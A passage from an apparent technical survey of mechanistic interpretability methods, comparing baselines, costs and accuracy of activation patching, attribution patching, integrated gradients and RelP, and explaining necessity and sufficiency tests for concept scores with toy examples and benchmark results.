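For direct attribution, using many random prompts as baselines and averaging the results gives the same answer as subtracting the dataset average. With patching, the two can differ because later components can be nonlinear. In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", the head writes (0, 2) or (0, −2), and the MLP layer responds only to positive values. Replacing the head's output on the positive review with the average, (0, 0), lowers the review's score by 3. Replacing it with the output from a randomly chosen review lowers the score by 3 half the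 time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, for an average drop of 1.5.

A contrast prompt narrows the question the most, sometimes too much. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden. Patching then finds components that distinguish these two people, but misses any that respond to political leaders in general. Similarly, comparing two film reviews misses components that detect that someone is giving an opinion, even if the model needs that information to work out the sentiment.

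### Where the baseline enters each method

With a baseline, a component's direct attribution becomes

w · (c − c_base)

where c is the component's output on the text and c_base is its baseline value. Saurez and colleagues use a contrast prompt for c_base. Su and colleagues compare each head's raw output with the concept vector, which makes the baseline zero. When they have no contrasting texts, as for "reasoning", they also leave out the subtraction that normally defines the concept vector. The vector then includes whatever the model writes on any text, so a head could rank highly just for writing some of that.

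In patching and attribution patching, c_base is the replacement value. In integrated gradients, it is one end of the line along which we average the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses a version with five points on the line from the word embeddings of a corrupted prompt to those of the original. Changing the corrupted prompt therefore changes both the gradients and the differences they are multiplied by.

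Sparse features and attribution graphs also have a baseline, though it is easier to miss. Splitting a concept score among features measures each feature's contribution relative to an activation of zero. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the same split for a reward model, which rates a chatbot's answers. The bias term is the score that remains when no feature is active, which may never happen with ordinary text.

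Biases can also distort the edges of a graph. Suppose a feature has a bias of −3, one component adds 4 to its input on every text, and another adds 1 only on positive reviews. The feature's activation on a positive review is 2. The first component gets a much larger edge than the second, although it mainly offsets the bias. Subtracting the edges of a matched negative review would leave only the second component's edge.

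Researchers usually switch off a feature by setting it to zero. This is less arbitrary than setting a head to zero, because most features are inactive on most tokens. Zero is a more questionable baseline for a feature that is active on nearly every prompt, like the top sentiment feature in Palit and colleagues' graphs.

Deleting the concept direction has a similar problem, because a score of zero isn't necessarily neutral. In the toy model, the positive review scores 3.5 and the negative one 0.5, so deleting the direction leaves a score lower than the negative review's. Moving the score to the midpoint of 2 would be a better way to remove the sentiment:

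x′ = x + (2 − S) w / ‖w‖²

### Missing information and false information

Replacing a component's output can affect the model in two ways, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the text. Spoofing adds false information, so that the model treats the text as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Only deletion should count when we measure how much the model depends on a component.

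Li and Janson try to minimise spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that damages the model's predictions least on average over the task, which they find by gradient descent. For a concept score, we could instead choose the constant that minimises the average squared change in S. If we count only the direct route to the target, that constant has the same dot product with w as the component's average output, so the two baselines give the same direct attribution and can differ only on indirect routes.

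*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but misleading if that part activates a route the model never uses on real text, because the intervention can then have the expected effect for the wrong reason.

To test whether researchers can detect this, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden routes in four language models that stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Measuring how far the altered activation was from its nearest natural neighbour did not reveal which successful interventions relied on a planted route. On a task about "he" and "she", this measure did worse than chance in every model, because the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations.

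Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They forced each neuron back into its normal range and checked whether the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a verb-agreement task, but only for an intervention designed to avoid the model's main directions. The test often misses unusual combinations of individually normal values, so the low rates don't rule out the problem.

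A common check on an intervention is whether the activations stay close to the originals. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on Gemma 3 kept activations at a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and changed their length by no more than 10%. Patching one token recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next token recovered none, although the activations moved about equally far at both. These results are good evidence that the patch didn't work by disrupting the model generally, but they don't show that it worked through the model's usual route.

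### What happened when researchers changed the baseline

Li and Janson compared baselines for every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small on a task from Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They ranked the components by how much replacing each one changed the model's predictions. They then compared that ranking with the one from a contrast prompt with unrelated names, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

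| Baseline | Rank correlation with the contrast prompt | Effect of the optimal constant as a share of this baseline's effect (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Dataset average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

A zero baseline changes the ranking of the components most and gives much larger effects. Li and Janson attribute the excess over the optimal constant's effects to spoofing. The optimal constant is chosen to do the least damage, so its small effects aren't evidence that it is a better baseline. Its agreement with the contrast prompt is stronger evidence, although the contrast prompt is only one possible reference.

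Using noise as the baseline can change both the size and the sign of an effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to a word's embedding with swapping the word for a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" for "Colosseum". They then restored parts of the original run and measured how much of the answer returned. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the highest effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped words. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared when they swapped the word.

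On the name task in GPT-2 small, noise gave a negative effect for a head that helps the model notice a repeated name. It also disrupted the heads that copy the answer, which normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. Replacing the word kept the usual attention pattern, with the names' roles swapped. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, though, as replacing words gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

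The result also depends on which word is changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the repeated name, they missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they changed the first mention and the other name, almost every variant of the method found all three.

Baselines also affect how complete a list of components appears to be. The usual test replaces everything outside the list with baseline values and measures how much of the model's performance remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues' explanation of the name task originally scored 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) obtained scores from below 0% to above 100% by varying the baseline, the token positions, and whether they replaced whole components or single connections. With the other choices fixed, values from another prompt gave lower scores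 than averages did, though the difference was statistically clear only when whole components were replaced. Averaging over more prompts raised the score.

A tiny model that Miller and colleagues studied shows why no baseline is correct for every purpose. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries information about position, which is the same for every text. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but replacing its value with the one from another text changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs in the explanation therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. Miller and colleagues ran three search algorithms using values from other texts. The algorithms appeared to make mistakes when compared with an answer key that assumed zeros, but all three were perfect when the key also assumed values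 from other texts.

The same issue complicates comparisons between baselines. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran one form of attribution patching with three baselines and measured how far the selected connections fell short of the full model, so lower scores are better. On the name task in GPT-2 small, contrast prompts scored 0.03, averages 0.29 and optimal constants 0.30. But the test also used contrast prompts, which favours that baseline. In a model with a known answer key, where higher scores are better, contrast prompts scored worst, at 0.73, compared with 0.78 for averages and 0.77 for optimal constants. The gap between baselines was also small in some models, such as Qwen-2.5, where all three scored between 0.15 and 0.18 on the name task.

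*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that 12 sets of components from different models and tasks scored almost the same in a patching test, but their scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00 when everything outside each set was replaced with zeros.

Li and Subramani provide the main evidence that the baseline sometimes matters little. Across six tasks and five models, they took the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples and replaced them with either zeros or averages. The accuracy losses from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97, or 0.80 to 0.86 for sets of neurons. However, Li and Subramani selected each set before varying the baseline, so this doesn't show that a different baseline would select the same components. Removing so many components at once may also do severe damage whatever replaces them.

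### When is a different list a different mechanism?

Changing the baseline may change the list of components without revealing a different mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) varied only the contrast prompts for a protein model that detects repeated sequences. The resulting lists shared a core of components, but some included many others. Rewording both prompts of a pair had a larger effect in GPT-2 small, where *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found little overlap between the connections selected for different wordings of a verb-agreement task. The paper concludes that the model processes the wordings differently.

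*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. They extracted 75 sets of connections from five Pythia models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The sets differed, even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency. Yet connections found with one group of words also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the performance. Before interpreting a difference between two baselines, we should therefore repeat the trace with the same baseline on new prompts to see how much the list changes anyway.

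### Evidence for concept scores

These comparisons measured predicted words, accuracy or loss rather than a concept score. Tigges and colleagues used contrast prompts, zeros and averages in their work on sentiment, but they too measured the effect on the model's output. Nadaf's reward models come closest to using a concept score, because their final score is a dot product with a fixed direction. The software can patch with a contrasting answer or zeros, but the reported patching experiments use only contrasting answers.

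Changing the baseline from c₁ to c₂ shifts each component's direct attribution by w · (c₁ − c₂), which we can calculate from stored runs. We need an experiment to find out how much the baseline changes indirect effects. A concept score may be less sensitive to the baseline than an output score, because the run stops at the target layer and fewer later components can respond to an unusual value, but nobody has measured this. A direct test would patch the same components with zeros, averages and values from matched prompts, measure S each time, and compare the rankings.

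## What do the methods cost, and how well do their estimates hold up?

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, each with 8 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 234 components. For a target after the last layer, some methods need thousands of times as much compute as others.

### Counting the runs

Direct attribution takes one forward pass per prompt and covers all 234 components. Splitting a head's share among source tokens only adds some arithmetic. Activation patching takes 234 runs per contrast pair, one for each component, plus two to record the original outputs. Patching each component separately at each of 20 tokens takes 4,680 runs.

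Path patching takes more compute because it tests pairs of heads. The 26 layers form 325 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and each layer pair contains 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of heads, which gives 20,800 routes from a sender to a receiver. Each route takes one run if we freeze everything between the sender and the receiver, because we can then compute the receiver's new input from the stored outputs. Treating a head's queries, keys and values as separate receivers multiplies the total number of runs by up to three.

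Tracing a target in the middle of the model takes much less compute. A target after 13 layers has only 117 components before it to patch and 4,992 routes between their heads, and each run can stop at the target.

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units we score. A backward pass needs about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equal to about four forward passes. This saves the most computation when the units are small, because there are more of them to score. Gemma-2-2B has about 240,000 neurons, so patching each one exactly would take about 240,000 forward passes.

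Integrated gradients take more computation, but how much more depends on the version. Mueller and colleagues use five steps. If the steps move the word embeddings from one prompt to the other, five forward and backward passes cover the whole model. If they move each layer's activations separately, Gemma-2-2B needs about 130 passes. That is more computation than patching all 234 of the model's whole components exactly, so this version only saves time on smaller units, such as neurons or connections. Zhang and Wang put the computation for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

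An attribution graph requires trained transcoders and one backward pass for each feature it traces. The toxicity graphs that Palit and colleagues built for Gemma kept about 350 features, but the standard tool traces features before pruning them, so such a graph may take more than 350 passes. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, which slows tracing and can make the table of edges too large to handle. Their tool therefore lets users limit how many features it traces.

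| Method | Cost on Gemma-2-2B | Shows | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 1 forward pass per prompt | What each component adds along w, and from which source token | Effects through later components; why a head attends where it does |
| Activation patching | 234 runs per pair, or 4,680 over 20 tokens | Each component's total effect | The route; components whose loss others make up for |
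| Path patching | 20,800 runs per pair for all routes between heads | Which component acts through which | Routes that matter only in combination |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per pair | Estimated total effects for units of any size | Effects hidden by saturated attention or by cancellation |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 5 or about 130 passes forward and back per pair | The same, with less error from curvature | Effects that need several components to change together |
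| RelP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per pair | The same as attribution patching, often more accurately | Changes in where heads attend, if attention is frozen |
| Attribution graph | 1 backward pass per traced feature, plus trained transcoders | Chains of features from the words to the target | Why heads attend where they do; whatever is in the error nodes |

### Do the estimates match exact patching?

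Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs exactly, and then calculated how well the estimates correlated with the true effects. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by the one for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
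| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

For attention and MLP outputs in Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary gradient is already accurate and RelP adds little. Neither method is reliable in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. With only one model of that size, we can't tell whether size is the cause.

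RelP has a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but Jafari and colleagues didn't apply it in these tests. Their correlations therefore don't measure how accurate RelP is with that rule, which later work on neurons uses.

Estimates can also be far from the true effects despite a high correlation. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. Estimates can even have the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model, GR00T N1.7. In another, π0.5, the type of instruction change with the largest positive estimate had a negative true effect.

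Some of the error is predictable and can be removed. In an example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components also tend to have the same sign. The paper's method therefore patches a small, varied sample of components, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all the components it hasn't patched. It uses the remaining runs to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17–26% less error than using the same time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

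The gains were bigger for effects averaged over many prompts. On factual questions, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75–79%. Learning the corrections takes many exact runs, but the paper projects that they will save more computation than that within a few thousand prompts.

Zhang and Wang's second-order correction doesn't need exact patching. A five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. A correction based only on the patched neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

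### Which methods find the best set of components?

Accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a good explanation, because components interact. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) from Mueller and colleagues tests sets of connections together. Each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them, and replaces the values of the rest with values from a contrast prompt. At each size, it measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. The score is the average distance from the full model's preference, so 0 is perfect.

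For Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

| Method | Name task | Multiple choice | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients from word embeddings | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients layer by layer | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Information flow routes | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
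| Random connections | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Whole components score poorly partly because of how the benchmark measures size. It counts each included component as all of its outgoing connections, so sets of whole components reach the size limit quickly.

Of the methods in the table, information flow routes is the most similar to direct attribution. It keeps a connection if the sender's output is similar to the receiver's input, without testing whether the connection affects the answer. It did about as badly as random selection in Gemma, but much better on arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B (0.22, compared with 0.75 for random connections). These results don't test direct attribution itself, which measures what a component writes along a chosen direction.

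Exact patching was too slow to run on Gemma. On the name task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best result, but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Attribution patching, which only estimates the effects that exact patching measures, did better there, at 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because they had to use fewer examples for exact patching and because effects measured one connection at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. A good MIB score therefore doesn't prove that the individual estimates are accurate.

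In 2025, the best average results on MIB came from integrated gradients that start from the word embeddings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gains by teams in a community competition later that year, but their results on the score used here were mixed. One team filtered out connections whose scores had unstable signs, positive on some examples and negative on others. Together with other changes to the selection, this lowered Gemma's score on the science questions from 0.04 to 0.03. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the team's method scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A method that scores entire paths got 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

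*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares RelP with integrated gradients on individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers ranked neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result and took ten backward passes instead of one. RelP didn't improve the results for sparse features of the residual stream, so its advantage depends on the type of unit. Arora and colleagues then used this neuron-level method for their ADAG graphs.

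RelP's advantage disappears on MIB, which uses much larger units. RelP averaged 0.08 over five tasks in Llama-3.1, the same as plain attribution patching, while the two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16. RelP's score comes from the best of several variants. Plain attribution patching is therefore a reasonable choice for connections between heads and MLP layers, and RelP for neurons.

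Neither choice is reliable for every task. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studied how models close nested parentheses, found that attribution patching on connections didn't give usable explanations, and used exact patching on the attention heads instead.

### How far can we trust the rankings?

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the usual type of score can rank the worse of two explanations higher. They took equal-sized sets of connections found by four search methods and scored each set by how closely it reproduced the full model's output probabilities. They also checked how often each set gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2–24.4% of comparisons, depending on the method, the set with the better score matched fewer of the model's answers.

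Some disagreement is inevitable because probabilities and answers are different measures, and a small change in probability can flip a close answer. The check on new prompts also replaces everything outside the set, so it isn't a perfect standard either. But differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods on MIB are too small to justify choosing one over another.

Methods with similar scores can also select very different components. Li and Subramani ran integrated gradients and RelP on six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, 23% of the components selected by either method were selected by both. Integrated gradients' selections for two different tasks had an overlap of 56%, so the choice of method changed the list more than the choice of task did. In the Gemma-2 models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the components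 that integrated gradients selected were MLP layers, and many of these recurred across tasks, so such a list provides little information about any particular concept.

### What carries over to a concept score

These benchmarks all measure the model's output, usually the difference in score between two answer words, rather than a concept score. MIB's second track tests directions inside the model by swapping the value along a direction and checking the answer, but it doesn't trace which components wrote that value.

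The run counts carry over, and so does one part of the accuracy. Because S = w · x is linear, its gradient along the direct route to the target is w everywhere, so a gradient estimate of that route is exact if the probe reads the raw stream. The MLP layer just before the target has no other route at the target token, so attribution patching gives its exact effect there. This exactness doesn't extend to the score for an output word, because the final normalisation comes between the stream and the score.

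Estimates for earlier components should also improve when the target is in the middle of the model. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and there are fewer layers to respond when the target is nearer. This is an inference, though, and the benefit may be small for a component in layer 2 when the target is in layer 20, because saturated attention and cancellation in the layers between them can still hide the component's effect.

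The ranking of the methods is less likely to carry over. RelP's advantage varies with the model and the type of unit even for output words, and a shorter route to the target could make it smaller. A set of components with a good MIB score may still fail to reproduce S, because it can preserve the choice between two words while losing much of the concept score. We also can't infer how many neurons write sentiment from the 200 that control verb agreement.

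In a model as small as Gemma-2-2B, researchers can measure how accurate the gradient estimates are for their own direction. With a target after layer 13, patching all 117 earlier components on 20 contrast pairs takes 2,340 shortened runs. Comparing the measured effects with the gradient estimates in size, sign and rank would show whether the estimates are accurate for whole components. Estimates for neurons and sparse features need a separate check, on both a random sample and the highest-ranked units.

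## How can one test whether the named components are necessary and sufficient?

A trace produces a list of components that supposedly account for the concept score S. To test the list, we change all of its components at once on a contrast pair and measure how far S moves. We can do this in two ways, one to test whether the components are necessary and the other to test whether they are sufficient.

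The necessity test is activation patching applied to the whole list. It starts from the positive prompt and gives the named components their outputs from the negative one:

necessity = (S₊ − S₊ with the components replaced) / (S₊ − S₋)

The sufficiency test starts from the negative prompt and gives the named components their outputs from the positive one:

sufficiency = (S₋ with the components restored − S₋) / (S₊ − S₋)

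As before, 0 means no effect and 1 means the score reaches the other prompt's score. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls the two directions of patching noising and denoising, and warns that neither result implies the other.

### When the two tests disagree

If components only add to the target's stream and nothing later responds to them, the tests always agree. Suppose the gap between the prompts is 3 and the named components account for 1.2 of it. Replacing their outputs lowers S by 1.2 and restoring them raises it by 1.2, so both tests give 1.2/3 = 0.4.

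The results can differ when a later component combines several signals. Take two attention heads that each write 1 on a positive review and 0 on a negative one, at right angles to w. An MLP layer reads their total, h, and writes along w by one of three rules:

| Rule | MLP layer adds to S | Necessity of one head | Sufficiency of one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.5 × h | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either | 3 if h is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
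| Both | 3 if h is 2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each head is sufficient but not necessary under the "either" rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the "both" rule. Testing the two heads together gives 1 for both necessity and sufficiency regardless of the rule, so testing components only one at a time can be misleading.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement to work out the rule. They search for important connections twice, once by replacing them and once by restoring them. Connections that matter only when replaced belong to a "both" rule, those that matter only when restored belong to an "either" rule, and those that matter in both searches have additive effects. If one search is stricter than the other, some additive connections end up in the wrong group. They also show that gradient estimates made on the positive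 prompt miss "either" rules entirely. In the example above, the MLP layer's output is flat around h = 2, so the gradient is zero for both heads.

The choice of measure can make components appear to follow a "both" rule when they don't. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, looked for the heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 that carry information about which of two names comes first. They swapped this information between prompts and counted how often the model's answer changed as expected. Swapping it in any single head never worked, and swapping it in the two most important heads together worked less than 20% of the time. The heads may need one another, but heads whose contributions add would give the same result if none of them were large enough to change the answer alone. A concept score can distinguish the two cases because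 it can register contributions too small to change the answer.

A component can also pass the sufficiency test even if it can't compute anything on its own. In the toy model with "great" and "terrible", restoring the MLP layer's output on the negative review brings back the whole gap, because that stored output already includes the effect of the attention head, which the MLP layer depends on.

To check whether the list contains the whole computation, the usual test is stricter and more suitable. On the positive prompt, it holds everything outside the list at its negative-prompt output and lets the listed components recompute. The MLP layer alone scores 0 because it reads −2 from the head, and the head alone scores 0 because the MLP layer stays switched off. Only the two together score 1.

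### Tests that pass by arithmetic

If no later component responds when w is erased from a head's output, S falls by exactly the head's direct attribution. The experiment then only repeats the attribution calculation, so it can't confirm that the head writes the concept. The drop would match the attribution for any head, even in an untrained model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same point about its own exact decomposition, calling it "an accounting identity" that doesn't test faithfulness.

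If later components do recompute, the only new information is how far the fall in S differs from that amount.

Selection can make a test partly circular too. As with the features that Palit and colleagues removed, components chosen for their estimated influence on S will usually move S. A more demanding test measures something that played no part in the selection:

- **New prompts.** The score should also fall on texts that nobody used to choose the components.
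- **A later layer.** If the target is at layer 14, we can fit a separate direction at layer 20 and check whether the score along it falls as well.
- **Behaviour.** Replacing the components might change the model's verdict on a film. This is evidence that the model uses what they write, although, as with the heads that control whether a model answers in French, the effect may come from something other than the concept direction.

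New prompts should vary the form of the text as well as its words. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to select connections in GPT-2 for the name task. Connections selected on sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler and −0.62 on sentences about three people. The first score was already poor, but testing only on two-person sentences would not have revealed the further drop on the other forms.

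### Comparing with random components and directions

A drop in S means little unless we know how much other components would have changed it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* selected heads on one sample of prompts and tested them on another, alongside random sets of the same size from the same layers. On one type of prompt, the full model favoured the right answer by a margin of 0.55. Keeping only the named heads reduced this margin by 0.28, compared with 0.65 for a random set and 0.69 for no heads. Only these controls revealed that the test was uninformative with a different replacement value, because keeping a random set or no heads then did no worse than keeping the named heads.

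Controls also show what score to expect from an irrelevant set. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random connections scored about 0.1 to 0.2, not 0, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. The connections left after removing the named ones scored about the same. Without the random sets for comparison, those scores might have looked like evidence that the explanation was incomplete.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests. The tests check whether a set of components preserves the model's performance, contains all the information critical to the task, and is as small as possible. In the flexible versions, researchers choose the comparison, such as beating a given share of random sets. Suppose we want to show that a set of heads beats more than 90% of random sets, and it beats all 50 that we draw. If its true share were 90% or less, the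 chance of this would be at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Beating random sets is still easy, though, if most heads in the model have nothing to do with the concept.

Random directions are an even easier control to beat. Tigges and colleagues swapped the score along their DAS direction between positive and negative reviews in Pythia-1.4B. At the best layer, this moved the model's preference between answers by 109.8% of the full gap on template reviews and 47.0% on real ones. Swapping the score along a random direction moved it by 0.4% and 0.1%.

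Beating random directions is weak evidence, because many directions unrelated to sentiment could do the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes, the effects of patching along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole stream. Pythia-1.4B's stream has 2,048 dimensions, so the average direction accounts for only about 0.05% of the total effect. A better control is a direction fitted in the same way to the same texts, but for another concept or with arbitrary labels.

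### Self-repair and cancellation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* compares self-repair to an "either" rule with an imperfect backup. It cites *The Hydra Effect*, which reports that when a component that adds X is removed, later components restore about 0.7X. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to a concept score would lower the score by only 0.6.

Holding the later components at their original outputs reveals the missing 1.4. We can also remove the suspected backups together with the head. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out that when circuits are redundant, a component may affect the behaviour only after the main circuit has been removed. A thorough test would therefore remove every subset of the named components, from both the explanation and the full model, and check that the two still match. Twenty components have about a million subsets, so in practice researchers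 can test only a sample.

Both tests can mislead when components cancel. Suppose that heads A and B each add 2 to the gap, head C subtracts 2, and no later component responds to their outputs, so the gap is 2. Head A alone scores 1 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, although B and C have equally large effects. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes such negative components as an unsolved problem for judging explanations. For a concept score, the table of direct attributions at least shows the contributions of B and C.

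### Can a patch work through a route the model doesn't use?

Researchers often make the narrower claim that a layer carries the concept along one particular direction. The obvious test is to change the layer's activation along only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this test can give the expected result even when the claim is false.

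Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The first number changes with the input but does not affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

Now take an input of 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and patch from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is

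2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5

An input of 5 would produce exactly this output, yet the patch never changed the number that carries the signal. The disconnected number differed between the inputs, and the patch added half of that difference to the dormant number. Patching only the disconnected number or only the dormant number does not change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to learn a direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP that represents which name comes first.

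| What they patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| All the neurons of the MLP layer | −8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% |

Swapping everything the MLP layer computes slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer doesn't normally carry this signal. A direction found after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers had an even stronger effect. The residual stream is thought to be less prone to such misleading effects, because earlier components can't bypass it at that token. Removing the part of the residual stream direction that three important later heads ignore left an effect of 127.5%.

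Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They apply the same check to the third hidden number in the tiny network, which obviously carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that the output ignores. Without that part, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the direction would fail the check even though it is correct. They also note that patching the MLP direction changed just 4.2% of the model's answers. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of objection in their own paper, saying that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect of this size could change the answer together.

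The objection to the check is sound, so removing the disconnected part isn't conclusive on its own. The comparison with the whole MLP layer is harder to dismiss. Copying everything the layer computed on the other prompt doesn't have the effect that the learned direction has. The layer might contain two opposite signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in so many layers.

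Tanyel and Ayvaz extend this comparison to any learned direction. Suppose that a stream changes by (1, 0) between two prompts, and that the output rises by 1 for each unit of either entry. Patching the whole stream raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the second entry, which is the same in both prompts. The rest of the stream's change would move the second entry back, and in total would change the output by −0.207. So a larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole stream is not evidence that the direction is a purer representation.

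Whether a direction has a larger effect than the whole state depends largely on how researchers train it. Across 14 models, DAS directions trained to make the other answer as likely as possible had a larger effect than the whole state on almost all tasks when patched just before the output. Training them to match the real effect removed most of the excess. Inside the models, the untrained difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state in total and the average gradient had 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. A difference of means is therefore a safer choice for these tests than a direction trained to maximise its effect.

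Comparing a direction patch with a patch of the whole state at the same place takes only a few extra runs. In one film review, patching a learned direction at the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 86% of the effect of swapping the entire review, while patching the whole state there produced only 10%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights, 89% of the learned direction's effect disappeared, so the patch had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

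### Different explanations can pass the same tests

Passing both tests doesn't make a set of components unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for connections that can complete the name task with everything else set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The resulting sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the two sets combined. After 20 such searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one set and 11 had appeared in all of them.

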